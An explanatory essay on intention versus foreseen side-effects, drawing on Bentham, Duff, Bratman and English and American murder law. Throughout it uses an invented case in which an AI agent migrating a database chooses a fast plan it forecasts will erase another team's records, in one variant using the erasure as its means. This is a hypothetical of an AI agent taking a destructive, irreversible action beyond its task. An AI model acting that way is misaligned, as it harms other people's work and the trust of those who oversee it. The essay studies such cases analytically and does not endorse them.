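# Intention and foreseen side-effects in AI systems

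## What is the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it?

A person intends a harm when they act in order to bring it about, and foresees it when they expect it to result from what they do, whether or not that is their aim. The two usually go together, but not when a person acts for an ordinary reason while knowing that somebody will almost certainly suffer as a result. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about whether such a person intends the suffering, and the question now arises for AI systems that make plans and forecast the results.

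In an invented example, the migration case, an AI agent has to move a company's database to a new server and has two plans. The agent forecasts a 99% chance that the fast plan will erase another team's records and a 1% chance that the slow plan will. It chooses the fast plan, and the other team loses its records.

In all three variants, the agent forecast the same loss of records and caused the same damage, but the loss played a different part in its choice. In the ignored variant, the agent compared the plans on speed alone. In the weighed variant, it counted the expected loss against the fast plan but judged that the time saved outweighed it. In the used variant, the loss helped the agent, because erasing the records freed the disk space that made the plan fast.

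An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, often with software tools, to complete a task. The agents discussed here are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers build them in two main ways.

A reinforcement-learning agent starts by acting more or less at random and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the results. Training adjusts the agent's internal parameters so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The trained agent takes a description of its situation as input and outputs an action. Some agents also have a predictive model, which they use to compare plans before acting.

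A language-model agent begins as a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then train it to follow instructions, using worked examples and scores from people or automatic checks. Ordinary software gives it a task, runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back as text until it finishes.

In either kind of system, training determines how much another team's records count in a choice, and there is normally no line of code that specifies this. An engineer who finds the records gone cannot tell from that alone which kind of system she is dealing with.

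### End, means and side-effect

An end is what an agent acts for. A means is something the agent brings about because it helps achieve the end. An agent directly intends an effect if it acts in order to bring that effect about, as an end or as a means. Any other effect of the action is a side-effect. In the migration case, the end is a database on a new server. The erasure is a means in the used variant and a side-effect in the ignored and weighed variants.

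Lawyers call a foreseen side-effect "obliquely" intended, a term they owe to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham called a consequence directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was a link in the chain of causes that led the person to act. He called it obliquely intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect was not a link in that chain. His example was the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag, saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, he killed the king with oblique intention. If he shot out of hatred, the death was his end. If he shot to rob the body, the death was his means, as the harm is in the used variant.

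Lawyers now generally use "oblique intention" (or "indirect intention") to mean acting while foreseeing a side-effect as virtually certain. Bentham required only that the consequence appear likely. In English law, the threshold is virtual certainty "barring some unforeseen intervention", a phrase that appears in the House of Lords judgment in Woollin (published on BAILII).

The philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), gives a rough guide to how certain a person is of an effect she foresees. She foresees it as certain if she fully expects it and would be amazed if it didn't happen, as probable if she would bet on it when forced to, and as possible if she sees a real chance of it but on balance expects it not to happen. A forecast of 99% fits the first description well enough.

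The dispute is over whether oblique intention is a kind of intention at all. On the Identity view, acting while foreseeing that an effect is virtually certain is a form of intending it. On the Inference view, that foresight is only evidence from which a jury may find intention.

### The aircraft bomber and the test of failure

The usual human example is a man who blows up an aircraft in mid-flight to claim on the insurance. He has nothing against the people on board, but he knows the explosion will almost certainly kill them. Jama (2024), in *Virtual certainty and foresight of consequences*, takes the example from an article by the lawyer Glanville Williams and the murder case of Hyam, and judges the man as blameworthy as one who bombs the aircraft in order to kill. A reader can accept this judgement about blame without settling what the man intends.

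Under Duff's test of failure, an agent directly intends an effect if she would regard her action as having failed had the effect not occurred. An intended effect gives her at least part of her reason for acting, so without it her action has at least partly failed. A side-effect makes no difference to whether her action succeeds. Duff applies the test to a Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. The explosion would have served his purpose just as well if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he was sure they would happen.

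If everyone on the aircraft happened to survive, the aircraft would still be wrecked, the insurer would still pay, and the bomber would have what he wanted. By the test, the deaths are therefore a side-effect. If the policy were instead on a passenger's life, her survival would ruin the scheme, so her death would be his means and he would intend it directly.

The migration case works the same way. Suppose the records survive. In the ignored variant, the database still arrives on time, and the outcome is no better or worse by the agent's own standard. In the weighed variant, the outcome is better than the agent expected, because a loss it had accepted didn't happen. In the used variant, the disk space is never freed, so the fast plan stalls. The agent directly intends the erasure only in this last variant.

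Duff is not certain, however, about whether the bomber intends the deaths. Some effects are so closely connected to the intended one that it seems absurd to separate them. For example, someone who intends to behead a man also intends to kill him. Perhaps destroying an aircraft in the air includes destroying what is in it, in which case the deaths are part of what the bomber intends. Duff tentatively distinguishes virtually certain side-effects from inseparable effects by whether some unexpected event could prevent the effect while the intended one still occurred. This is possible for a virtually certain side-effect but not for an inseparable effect. He admits that he is uncertain about this distinction and thinks the boundary may stay partly indeterminate.

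The ignored and weighed variants are easier cases than the aircraft, because the forecast gives a one-in-a-hundred chance that the database arrives and the records survive. There would be no such chance if the agent planned to wipe the whole shared disk and write the database over it.

The test also groups the ignored and weighed variants together, although many people would care about the difference between the agents. Duff's second distinction, between what a person intends and what she does intentionally, bears on this. Someone who crosses a snow-covered lawn knows that she will leave footprints. If nobody has any reason to want the snow unmarked, it is odd to say that she marked it intentionally. If there is such a reason, the walker has to answer for the marks and has made them intentionally, though she did not cross the lawn in order to make them. The difference depends on whether she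 ought to have attended to the effect, and her own view does not decide that.

So the records do not become like the snow just because an agent gives them no weight. On Duff's account, a human technician in either position would have erased the records intentionally without intending to erase them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) has a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intends nor desires the harm.

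### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence

Criminal law usually distinguishes more states of mind than intending and foreseeing. For most serious offences, the prosecution must prove a mental element (mens rea) as well as the act. The best-known scale of these mental states is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a page from an open legal casebook, explains that the Code was meant to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose provisions on the mental element show the Code's influence.

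The terms run from most to least culpable. The definitions below are those for the result of an action, and the examples are invented.

| Mental element | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A technician wipes a rival team's records so that the team will miss its deadline |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | To save an hour, he runs a clean-up script that he knows will almost surely wipe the records |
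| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave | He notices that the disk may hold another team's records, does not check, and runs the script |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not, in a gross departure from reasonable care | It never occurs to him that others use the disk, though any competent technician would have looked |

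Proof of a more culpable mental state also counts as proof of the less culpable ones, so if a statute requires recklessness, proof of purpose or knowledge is enough. If a statute names no mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

The Code uses "intentionally" to mean only "purposely". If the deaths are a side-effect, an American lawyer who follows the Code will say that the aircraft bomber kills knowingly, not intentionally. An English lawyer may say that the same man has oblique intention. Much of the apparent disagreement about such cases, though not all, comes from this difference in words.

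If the agent in the migration case were a person, the used variant would count as purpose and the other two as knowledge. Knowledge does not depend on what the person wants. In a 2021 opinion summarised in the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan restated knowledge as awareness that a result is practically certain, "whatever his affirmative desire".

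### Motive, desire and "intentionality"

Desire is easy to confuse with intention, but each can occur without the other. Duff discusses a fugitive who boards a plane to Manchester, a city he dislikes. If he picks that plane because Manchester is his best escape route, he intends to go there even though he dislikes it. If he takes the first plane out, wherever it is going, he does not intend to go to Manchester, since landing at Luton would suit him just as well. A person can also expect a side-effect and be glad of it without having acted to bring it about. An AI agent in the used variant need not want the records gone, except in the sense that it acts on a plan that works by removing them.

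A motive, as Bentham put it, is the cause of an intention. Tyrrel would intend the king's death whether he hated the king or wanted to rob him, but his motive would differ. Bentham thought the phrase "good intention" was ambiguous because it can refer either to the consequences a person has in view or to the person's motive.

Philosophers also use "intentionality" in a different sense, to mean that thoughts and sentences are about things. A belief that it is raining has intentionality in this sense because it is about the weather, but a person can hold that belief without intending anything. (Bentham's chapter "Of Intentionality" uses the word in the ordinary sense, concerning what people intend.) An AI agent's forecast may well be about the other team's records, but that does not mean the agent intends anything towards them.

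### Why the label matters

Some legal rules depend on intention alone, so the words used to define it can decide a case. Jama recounts the case of Woollin, in which a man in a rage threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface and killed him. The trial judge told the jury they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a substantial risk of serious harm. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter, because the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter.

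The moral importance of this distinction is debatable. The Law Commission's consultation paper *Murder Manslaughter and Infanticide* (2005) adopted an earlier committee's view that killing with intent to do serious injury is in a "different class" from even gravely reckless killing. But it also provisionally proposed a new offence of "second degree murder" that would include both killing with intent to do serious injury and killing through reckless indifference to death.

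During the Second World War, Mr Steane was trapped in Germany with his family and made radio broadcasts for the Germans under threats to himself and his family. A jury convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy "with intent to assist the enemy", but the appeal court overturned the conviction because he may have meant only to save his family. He has a defence under the test of failure because, as Duff observes, he would have made the broadcasts even if he had thought they would hinder the German war effort. Critics reply that the same argument would acquit a man who broadcast for money, and that Steane's proper defence was duress. They also raise the problem of the inseparable effect, arguing that broadcasting for the enemy is itself assisting the enemy.

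Moral rules can have the same structure. The doctrine of double effect, roughly, permits some harms as side-effects, given a good enough reason, but forbids the same harms as ends or means. Such a rule might allow an agent the fast plan in the weighed variant but forbid it in the used variant, even though the other team's loss of records, and the forecast of that loss, are the same in both. Bentham would have seen little difference between the variants. On Duff's reading, he classed direct and oblique intention together because he thought people equally responsible for both.

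## In law, is foresight of near-certain harm intention or only evidence of it?

To convict someone of murder, an English jury must be sure that he intended to kill or to cause really serious injury. English judges have treated foresight that such harm is virtually certain both as intention and as only evidence of it, sometimes within one judgment.

On the Identity view, a jury that is sure the defendant foresaw near-certain harm must find intention. On the Inference view, this foresight is only evidence of intention, which is a separate state of mind, so the same jury may still find that the defendant did not intend the harm. Lawyers call the Identity view a rule of substantive law, which defines intention, and the Inference view a rule of evidence, which governs how a jury may infer it.

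In most trials the two views lead to the same verdict. They diverge when a jury is sure both that the accused foresaw the harm and that he had a different aim. The aircraft bomber is one example, and a human technician in the weighed variant of the migration case would be another if the offence required intention.

### The presumption about natural consequences

Nineteenth-century lawyers had a version of the same dispute. Handler (2024), in *Criminal Intent in Nineteenth-Century England*, traces the presumption that a person intends the natural and probable consequences of his actions. William Farrington set fire to a mill and was charged under a statute that required an intent to injure or defraud. The trial produced no evidence of ill will, but the judges upheld his conviction, ruling that anyone who acts wilfully "necessarily intends" what must follow from the act. Lord Ellenborough went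 further in the case of John Dixon, who supplied noxious bread to children at the Royal Military Asylum, holding that intention was "an inference of law" even where the injurious consequence was only probable.

Judges relied on the presumption where intention was hard to prove, and defendants could not give sworn evidence to rebut it until 1898. Handler shows that treatises at the start of the Victorian period described the presumption as a rule of evidence. By the end of the period, some commentators thought it was irrebuttable and as much a rule of law as of evidence.

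The presumption went furthest in the case of Smith, reported in 1961, which Lord Steyn recounts in his leading speech in the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). Smith tried to avoid arrest by driving off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The Law Lords, then the country's highest judges, held that Smith had foreseen death or serious injury as likely. They also held that the law would treat him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed the second ruling in 1967, and since then juries have had to ask what the defendant himself had in mind. The change left open how much foresight was enough, and whether foresight was intention at all.

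### From high probability to virtual certainty

Mrs Hyam burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew it was highly probable that she would cause death or serious injury. The Law Lords upheld the conviction by three to two. In the majority, one judge required foresight of a high probability, another of a probability, and the third only of a serious risk.

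Ten years later, in Moloney, the Law Lords narrowed the test. Moloney and his stepfather had argued about which of them could load and fire a shotgun faster, and Moloney shot him dead. Lord Bridge treated foresight as a matter of evidence and said that the foreseen probability had to be "little short of overwhelming". He advised judges to leave the word "intention" unexplained if they could, and otherwise to ask the jury whether death or serious injury was a natural consequence of the act and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. A jury that answered yes to both could infer intention.

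Lord Bridge's own example, which Duff later discussed, fitted the Identity view better. Lord Bridge said that a man who boards a plane he knows is bound for Manchester "conclusively demonstrates" his intention to go there. If the demonstration is conclusive, the jury has nothing left to infer.

The phrase "natural consequence" soon caused a problem in court. In Hancock and Shankland, two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge onto a road where a taxi was taking another miner to work. The block killed the driver. The two miners said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the passenger. The jury was asked Lord Bridge's two questions and convicted them of murder. But a driver's death can be a natural consequence of dropping concrete on a road even when it is far from certain. The Court of Appeal quashed the murder convictions, and the Law Lords agreed that the questions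 were misleading because they left out probability.

Lord Scarman suggested a sliding scale. The more probable a consequence is, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it, and if he foresaw it, the more likely it is that he intended it. This is a pure version of the Inference view, in which foresight has no threshold and only adds weight to the evidence of intention. It gave judges little to tell a jury that asked how probable a consequence had to be.

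The Court of Appeal set a threshold in Nedrick. Nedrick had poured paraffin through the front door of a house and lit it, and a child died. The facts were very like those of Hyam. Lord Lane's model direction told juries that they were not entitled to infer intention unless they felt sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant appreciated this. Mrs Hyam might well have escaped a murder conviction under that direction because, as Duff observes, people often get out of such fires.

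### Why one verb mattered

In Woollin, Lord Steyn approved Lord Lane's direction but replaced "infer" with "find". The academic lawyers Glanville Williams, J. C. Smith and Andrew Ashworth had complained that "infer" made the direction less clear.

The change pointed towards the Identity view. To infer is to reason from one fact to another, so a jury that infers intention from foresight treats them as two different things. A jury that finds intention may only be recognising that the foresight it has already established is a form of intention. Lord Steyn's other remarks support this reading. He said the effect of the direction was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". He also described it as stating what state of mind is sufficient for murder when the defendant had no purpose to kill or seriously injure.

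But the direction still specified only when juries were *not* entitled to find intention. In the absence of purpose, foresight of a virtual certainty was necessary for that finding but not sufficient. Similarly, a rule that nobody may claim a pension unless they are over 65 does not give a pension to everyone over 65. The jury still decided on all the evidence. Stark (2013), in *It's Only Words*, reads the resulting law as allowing juries to find intention from such foresight without obliging them to.

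The Court of Appeal took the cautious reading in Matthews and Alleyne in 2003. According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, attackers stole a man's bank card as he left a club, and he lost his glasses. Later, as he tried to flag down a car for help, they passed him again, forced him into their own car and threw him off a bridge into a wide river, where he drowned. One of the defendants testified that the man had said he could not swim.

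The trial judge told the jury that it could find the necessary intent proved if each defendant appreciated that death was virtually certain. The Court of Appeal held that the judge had misdirected the jury by turning the direction in Woollin into a rule of substantive law, a point the law had "not yet" reached. It still upheld the convictions, because it could not see how any jury could have failed to find that the defendants intended the man's death if they knew he was virtually certain to die and had no intention of saving him. The court saw "very little to choose" between a rule of evidence and a rule of law when the threshold is as high as virtual certainty.

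English courts therefore adopted the Inference view while treating the gap between the views as tiny. The gap was tiny in Matthews and Alleyne because the attackers' aim was in dispute. The prosecution argued that they drowned the man so that he could not identify them, and throwing a man who cannot swim off a bridge is good evidence of an aim to kill him. But a jury that already accepts that the aircraft bomber acted only for the insurance money learns nothing more about his aim from his foresight of the deaths.

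### Equal blame and the odd inference

This is a serious difficulty for the Inference view. Foresight can be evidence of intention only if intention is something else. If intention means acting in order to bring about the deaths, the jury has no ground for finding it in the bomber's case, and if it means something wider, the judge has not told the jury what. In the paper *R v Woollin*, Alhajri (2021) reports that critics of Lord Bridge's approach, including the criminal lawyer William Wilson, asked what state of mind the jury was supposed to find. Cathleen Kaveny named a 2004 article after this puzzling step, "Inferring Intention from Foresight". The Identity view does not require the jury to make that inference.

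The threshold is awkward for the Inference view too. Evidence normally comes in degrees, as it did on Lord Scarman's scale. *Woollin*, a commentary on the case, asks whether foresight counts as evidence only above some level of probability, or whether a jury may consider it at any level. A sharp cut-off at virtual certainty makes more sense as part of a definition of intention than as a rule for weighing evidence.

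The main positive argument for the Identity view is that the bomber seems as much to blame as someone who kills on purpose. He has chosen to do something he knows will kill the passengers, so he cannot blame their deaths on bad luck. Duff points out that a person who is certain of an effect cannot truly hope to avoid it, though she may idly wish to. The argument goes that if the two killers are equally blameworthy, the law is wrong to treat only one of them as a murderer.

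Duff accepts much of this but denies that it shows what the bomber intends. He thinks equal blame is a reason for the same verdict, but that the law can reach that verdict without broadening the meaning of "intention". It can define murder to include killing intentionally, in Duff's sense, as well as killing with the intention to kill, and he would convict on either ground.

In English law, an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder if the victim dies. Duff would require that intention to be direct, so someone who foresaw serious injury only as a side-effect, and did not foresee death, would not be a murderer. The law could not make this distinction if it used a single definition of intention that included foreseen side-effects.

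Equal blame for intended and foreseen harm is also harder to defend outside killing. Duff discusses Gillick, a case about doctors who prescribe contraceptives to girls under sixteen. Such a doctor knows that the prescription will make it easier for someone to commit the offence of unlawful sexual intercourse. On the Identity view, she seems to intend to assist that offence, and J. C. Smith argued that in law she does. Duff replies that her role limits what she has to answer for, because her duty is to her patient's health. A shopkeeper who sells contraceptives knowing the same thing has no such role, and a court may hold him responsible for assisting the offence. Both have the same foresight, so foresight alone cannot explain treating them differently.

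In Woollin, Lord Steyn did not assume that "intent" has the same meaning throughout criminal law, and he confined his attention to murder. The rule in Woollin therefore does not apply to the doctor. But this limit also weakens the claim that foresight of a virtual certainty *is* intention, because if it were, it would be intention in every offence.

### Ordinary usage and the sympathetic defendant

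Supporters of the Inference view can appeal to the way people talk. Duff remarks that someone who drinks a bottle of whisky may be sure he will have a hangover, but he does not drink it with the intention of getting one. Judges who tell juries to give "intention" its everyday meaning can hardly expect them to count the hangover as intended.

But everyday speech gives some support to both sides. Someone who denies that the bomber intended to kill the passengers may readily say that he killed them intentionally. In Hyam, Lord Cross spoke of "two different shades of meaning", and Duff thinks the courts went wrong by trying to fit both into one definition. Lord Steyn thought it unhelpful to answer a sensible question from jurors by telling them that "intention" is an ordinary English word.

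Another argument for the Inference view concerns defendants whom few people would want to call murderers. Alhajri gives the example of a parent who throws a child from the window of a burning building to save it from the fire. If the parent foresees serious injury as virtually certain and the child dies, then on the Identity view the parent has the mental element of murder. The parent would avoid conviction only if a defence applied or the prosecutor decided not to bring the case. On the Inference view, the jury can decline to find that the parent intended any harm.

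This freedom matters particularly in murder. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *Homicide law* (2025) that murder is the only offence with a mandatory life sentence, so after a conviction the judge decides only the minimum term. A jury that sympathises with the parent therefore has good reason to let that sympathy affect its verdict.

However, the direction gives jurors no guidance on how the parent differs from the bomber. Both foresaw the harm, and neither acted in order to cause it. The obvious difference is that the parent had a good reason for acting, but judges also tell juries that motive is not intention. According to Alhajri, the legal theorist Alan Norrie considers it artificial to separate intention from motive and desire. If Norrie is right, jurors who acquit the parent are making a moral judgement about his motive, which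 the law treats as a finding about his intention.

The same freedom would let one jury convict the aircraft bomber and another acquit him on identical facts. Stark objects more generally to mental-element words whose definitions vary with the context, because citizens need to know in advance what will expose them to punishment, and the discretion of those who apply the law must be controlled. He would give each word one clear meaning across the criminal law and add new words wherever that left a gap. An advocate of the Inference view could reply that hard cases are rare enough for juries to handle, and Alhajri thinks the direction works in most murder trials. But even if hard cases are rare, a jury that has to decide one still gets no more guidance.

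### Effects that are certain only if the plan works

Suppose the aircraft bomber has a poor detonator, which he expects to work four times in ten. If the bomb explodes, the passengers are 99% certain to die. If it does not explode, they are safe. When he plants it, the probability that they will die is 0.4 × 0.99, or about 40%, so on a literal reading of the direction in Woollin, he does not foresee their deaths as virtually certain. If the bomb then kills them, he has a better answer to the charge of murder than a bomber with a good detonator, although both wanted the bomb to explode.

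In 1993 the Law Commission had proposed a definition that deals with this. A person would act intentionally with respect to a result if it was his purpose to cause it, or if he knew that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events" if he succeeded in his purpose of causing some other result. For the bomber, the relevant probability becomes that of the deaths given the explosion, which is 99%, so the unreliable detonator no longer helps him. Duff adopts a similar rule for what a person brings about intentionally.

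Under the conditional form, some bombers who kill have no oblique intention to kill. Lord Steyn considered a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of a bomb-disposal team. He accepted that the terrorist might not have foreseen this death as a virtual certainty and so might not be guilty of murder, but he thought manslaughter an adequate alternative, since it can carry a life sentence. Suppose the terrorist wants only to destroy a building and has given a warning. The conditional form asks what she expects to happen if the building blows up. If the disposal team might not be beside the bomb at that moment, her plan can succeed without killing anyone, and she has no oblique intention to kill. If she has timed the bomb so that somebody is bound to be working on it when it explodes, she does have that intention. Doubt about whether the plan will harm anyone if it works can therefore rule out oblique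 intention, but doubt about whether the plan will work does not.

The Commission also wanted an exception under which a person would not obliquely intend a result if his whole purpose in acting was to avoid it. Suppose the parent in the burning building knows that the fire will certainly kill the child and that the fall almost certainly will. He throws the child out in the slim hope that it will live. The exception would cover him because the child's death would defeat his purpose, but it would not cover the bomber, whose purpose doesn't depend on whether the passengers die.

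Duff reasons in the same way about a surgeon whose operation gives a patient his only chance of survival but will probably kill him. If he dies, the operation has failed, and she has not killed him intentionally.

Itzhak Kugler, in *The Definition of Oblique Intention* (2004), argues against the Commission's exception. He finds its justifications unconvincing and holds that the reasons for a doctrine of oblique intention apply even to someone whose whole purpose is to avoid the result. His objection is strongest against those who base the Identity view on what the defendant knew. The parent knows that the fall is virtually certain to kill the child, just as the bomber knows that the explosion is virtually certain to kill the passengers. If that knowledge means the bomber intends the deaths, it should also mean the parent intends the child's death. The parent's good purpose would then be a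 reason to excuse or justify the act, but not to deny that he intended the death.

A supporter of the exception could reply that the bomber accepts the deaths in pursuing something else he wants, while the parent is trying to prevent the only death in question. This moral difference is real, but it concerns their purposes, so relying on it means giving up the claim that foresight is enough by itself. The exception is also narrower than it appears. A parent who expects the fall to break the child's bones but not to kill the child acts to avoid death, not injury. If the child then dies, the parent may still have obliquely intended serious injury, which is enough for murder in English law.

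The Commission's final report, *Murder, Manslaughter and Infanticide* (November 2006), recommended something closer to the Inference view. A person would intend a result if he acted in order to bring it about. A judge who believed that justice might require a wider understanding would tell the jury that it "may" find intention if the defendant thought the result a virtually certain consequence of his action. That wording does not cover a result that would be virtually certain only if the defendant's plan succeeded, so on a literal reading the bomber with the poor detonator benefits again.

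The government decided not to implement the 2006 recommendations on homicide offences. In December 2024 the Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission to revisit homicide law, including how it defines the mental elements. When the Commission called for evidence in August 2025, it had not yet taken a provisional position.

### Knowledge as a separate category

The American Model Penal Code avoids the problem by giving foresight of a practical certainty its own name, "knowledge". For each offence, the legislature can say whether the prosecution must prove purpose or only knowledge. The Code defines murder to include both killing purposely and killing knowingly, so a jury can convict the aircraft bomber without deciding whether he intended the deaths.

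This answers the argument from equal blame, because the same offence covers both killers, and it fits ordinary usage, because nobody has to call a side-effect intended. It also removes the odd inference, because a jury that is sure of the defendant's knowledge has already found the mental element. But the jury loses the freedom it has under the Inference view in sympathetic cases. The parent at the window would have to rely on a defence, and the Code provides a general one for people who cause a harm to avoid a greater one.

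The Code's approach resembles Duff's distinction between intended and intentional killing. But for Duff, a person brings about a foreseen side-effect intentionally only if she can properly be asked to answer for it, and knowledge under the Code does not require that judgement.

Legislators still have to decide when knowledge should count as much as purpose. For murder, the drafters treated the two alike. For helping with another person's crime, they required a purpose of promoting or facilitating it, so a shopkeeper who merely knows that his goods will help a customer commit a crime is not an accomplice. An English court that applied the Identity view to the same shopkeeper could reach the opposite result. The American solution makes this choice in the definition of each offence, where readers of the statute can see it, rather than in the definition of intention.

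A separate category for knowledge also doesn't deal with the unreliable detonator. At 40%, the bomber is not practically certain that anyone will die, so he does not kill knowingly. The drafters covered such people by counting a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. That test depends on the defendant's attitude to the risk as well as his estimate of it. Stark cites a proposal by the American lawyer Alan Michaels to add "acceptance" to the Code as a further mental state, and German law has long had a category for people who foresee a possible harm and put up with it.

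## How does knowingly tolerating a harm differ from aiming at it?

A person who knowingly tolerates a harm foresees it and goes ahead anyway, but does not act in order to cause it. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick left this distinction out of his definition of "intention". In *The Methods of Ethics*, he proposed that people intend every consequence they foresee as certain or probable. According to *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (Enoch, 2007), he chose this definition because he thought any narrower one would let people evade responsibility.

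Sidgwick's proposal goes further than the Identity view, which covers only virtually certain effects. On his definition, the agent in the migration case would intend the erasure in all three variants, and would still intend it if the forecast chance of erasure were 60%.

Elizabeth Anscombe attacked Sidgwick's definition in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She imagined a man who supports a child and has to choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, which would end his support. On Sidgwick's definition, he would be as responsible for that loss as if he had stopped paying because he was tired of it. He may then conclude that the disgraceful act is the lesser wrong and do it. Anscombe held instead that people are not responsible for the bad consequences of good actions. That is hard to accept as it stands, since a good action can cause harm that a more careful person would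 have avoided.

The legal philosopher John Finnis replied to the wide definition by distinguishing what a person plans from what she expects to result. Someone who hangs curtains knows that the sun will fade them, but fading them is not part of her plan. This is a good point about the word "intend", but it does not answer Sidgwick's worry about responsibility.

On Duff's account, people are responsible for more than they intend. He says that Barrett, who blew up the prison wall, intended "to explode a bomb despite the fact that it would cause death". The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had suggested that someone in Barrett's position intends the explosion *and* the deaths. Duff objects that "and" wrongly implies that Barrett acted partly for the sake of the deaths. He uses "despite" because the deaths were a reason against the bombing. Barrett has to answer for acting against that reason, so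 he cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that he had another aim.

Benefits that are foreseen but not intended don't earn praise, although such harms can earn blame. In another of Duff's examples, an employer opens a factory in a poor district because labour is cheap there, knowing that this will help the unemployed. He does not help them intentionally and deserves no praise for it, but he could still be blamed if he knew that the factory would poison them. Sidgwick's definition does not distinguish between the two foreseen effects.

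### What an intention does

Michael Bratman, an American philosopher who studies planning, gives the most detailed account of the difference. His book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) compares two imaginary pilots, in a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Both want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. He knows this will kill the children and has worried about it a great deal, but he has decided that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs the harm.

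Bratman's argument starts from the roles intentions play in a person's thinking. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, lists three of them. A person who intends to do something has to work out how to do it. She also has to rule out plans that conflict with the intention, unless she gives it up. Finally, the intention usually leads her to try to do what she intends.

The children's deaths play all three roles for Terror Bomber. He has to work out how to kill them, which means finding out when the school is full and which bombs will destroy it. If he keeps his plan, he cannot order a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, even if the movement would bring some advantage. If he learns in mid-flight that the children have moved to another building, he has a reason to change course and follow them.

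The children's deaths play none of these roles for Strategic Bomber. He has to work out how to destroy the plant, but not how to kill the children. He can order the troop movement, and he will probably be glad of the evacuation. If the children move, he still flies to the plant.

Both pilots expect the same deaths, and Terror Bomber might regret them more than Strategic Bomber does, so the difference between them lies in neither what they foresee nor how they feel. Bratman's account concerns what a person would do if circumstances changed. It usually agrees with the test of failure, but it also applies before anyone knows the outcome.

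The agents in the migration case could differ in the same way, if AI agents have plans in Bratman's sense. If the records were locked, the agent in the used variant would look for another way to delete them, while the agent in the weighed variant would carry on with the move.

### Choosing the whole package

Strategic Bomber compared bombing the plant and killing the children with leaving the plant alone, and chose the first. Bratman thinks honesty requires the bomber to see the choice this way. If he considered each cost separately and then put it aside, he might approve a plan whose costs together outweighed its benefits. But Bratman saw that if the bomber chose the whole package, it is hard to explain why he intends only part of it.

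Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents the difficulty as three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

- A fully rational person can foresee an important side-effect of her action without intending it.
- If she considered that side-effect while deciding, her decision includes bringing it about.
- She intends to do whatever she decides to do.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman rejects the second claim. He thinks decisions should contain only an end and the means to it, because including anything more would waste mental effort, and a person can keep track of side-effects through her beliefs. Rozeboom replies with the case of a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but finds the choice so uncomfortable that he treats leaving the child at school as a prediction and never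 decides to do it. Rozeboom argues that this leaves him partly undecided, because he has not settled the question that made the choice hard.

Bratman keeps the second claim and rejects the third. He says people have standing policies, such as a policy against killing innocents, that can keep a side-effect out of an intention even when the decision includes it. Strategic Bomber decides on the whole package, including the deaths, but his policy stops him from intending them.

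As Rozeboom points out, a pilot with no such policy has no filter to keep the deaths out of his intention, so it seems he should intend the whole package. Oddly, two pilots could then make the same calculation and drop the same bombs, yet only the less scrupulous one would intend to kill. Peet adds that policies have exceptions, so Strategic Bomber may be making an exception to his. If he isn't, he is violating a policy he still holds, which is inconsistent even if he doesn't intend the deaths.

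Rozeboom's own solution starts earlier, while the person is still deliberating. To consider an option, she has to give it a purpose. He describes this as a conditional intention to act for that purpose if she decides to act. Her decision then has to take account of the drawbacks that made her hesitate, but her resulting intention concerns only the action and its purpose. This explains why a pilot without scruples can leave the deaths out of his intention too.

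Peet instead revises the account of intention, so that a person intends to do one thing rather than another. In his example, Ben is paid to fill a house with poisonous gas, discovers a family inside and keeps pumping. Peet thinks Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but does not intend to kill them *rather than let them live*, because he would spare them if he could still fill the house. This lets Peet keep a version of the view that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it, which Bratman (1984) called the Simple View in *Two Faces of Intention*. The drawback is that the question of whether Ben intended to kill has no complete answer until someone specifies the alternative. A court that adopted Peet's theory would still have to decide which comparison was legally relevant.

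Rozeboom's solution fits Bratman's three roles more closely. Once Strategic Bomber has decided, he has nothing further to work out about the deaths, and all his remaining plans concern the plant.

### Describing the aim narrowly

These accounts assume there is a fact about what a person's plan includes. The problem of closeness is that she can describe her aim so narrowly that even an obvious harm seems to fall outside it.

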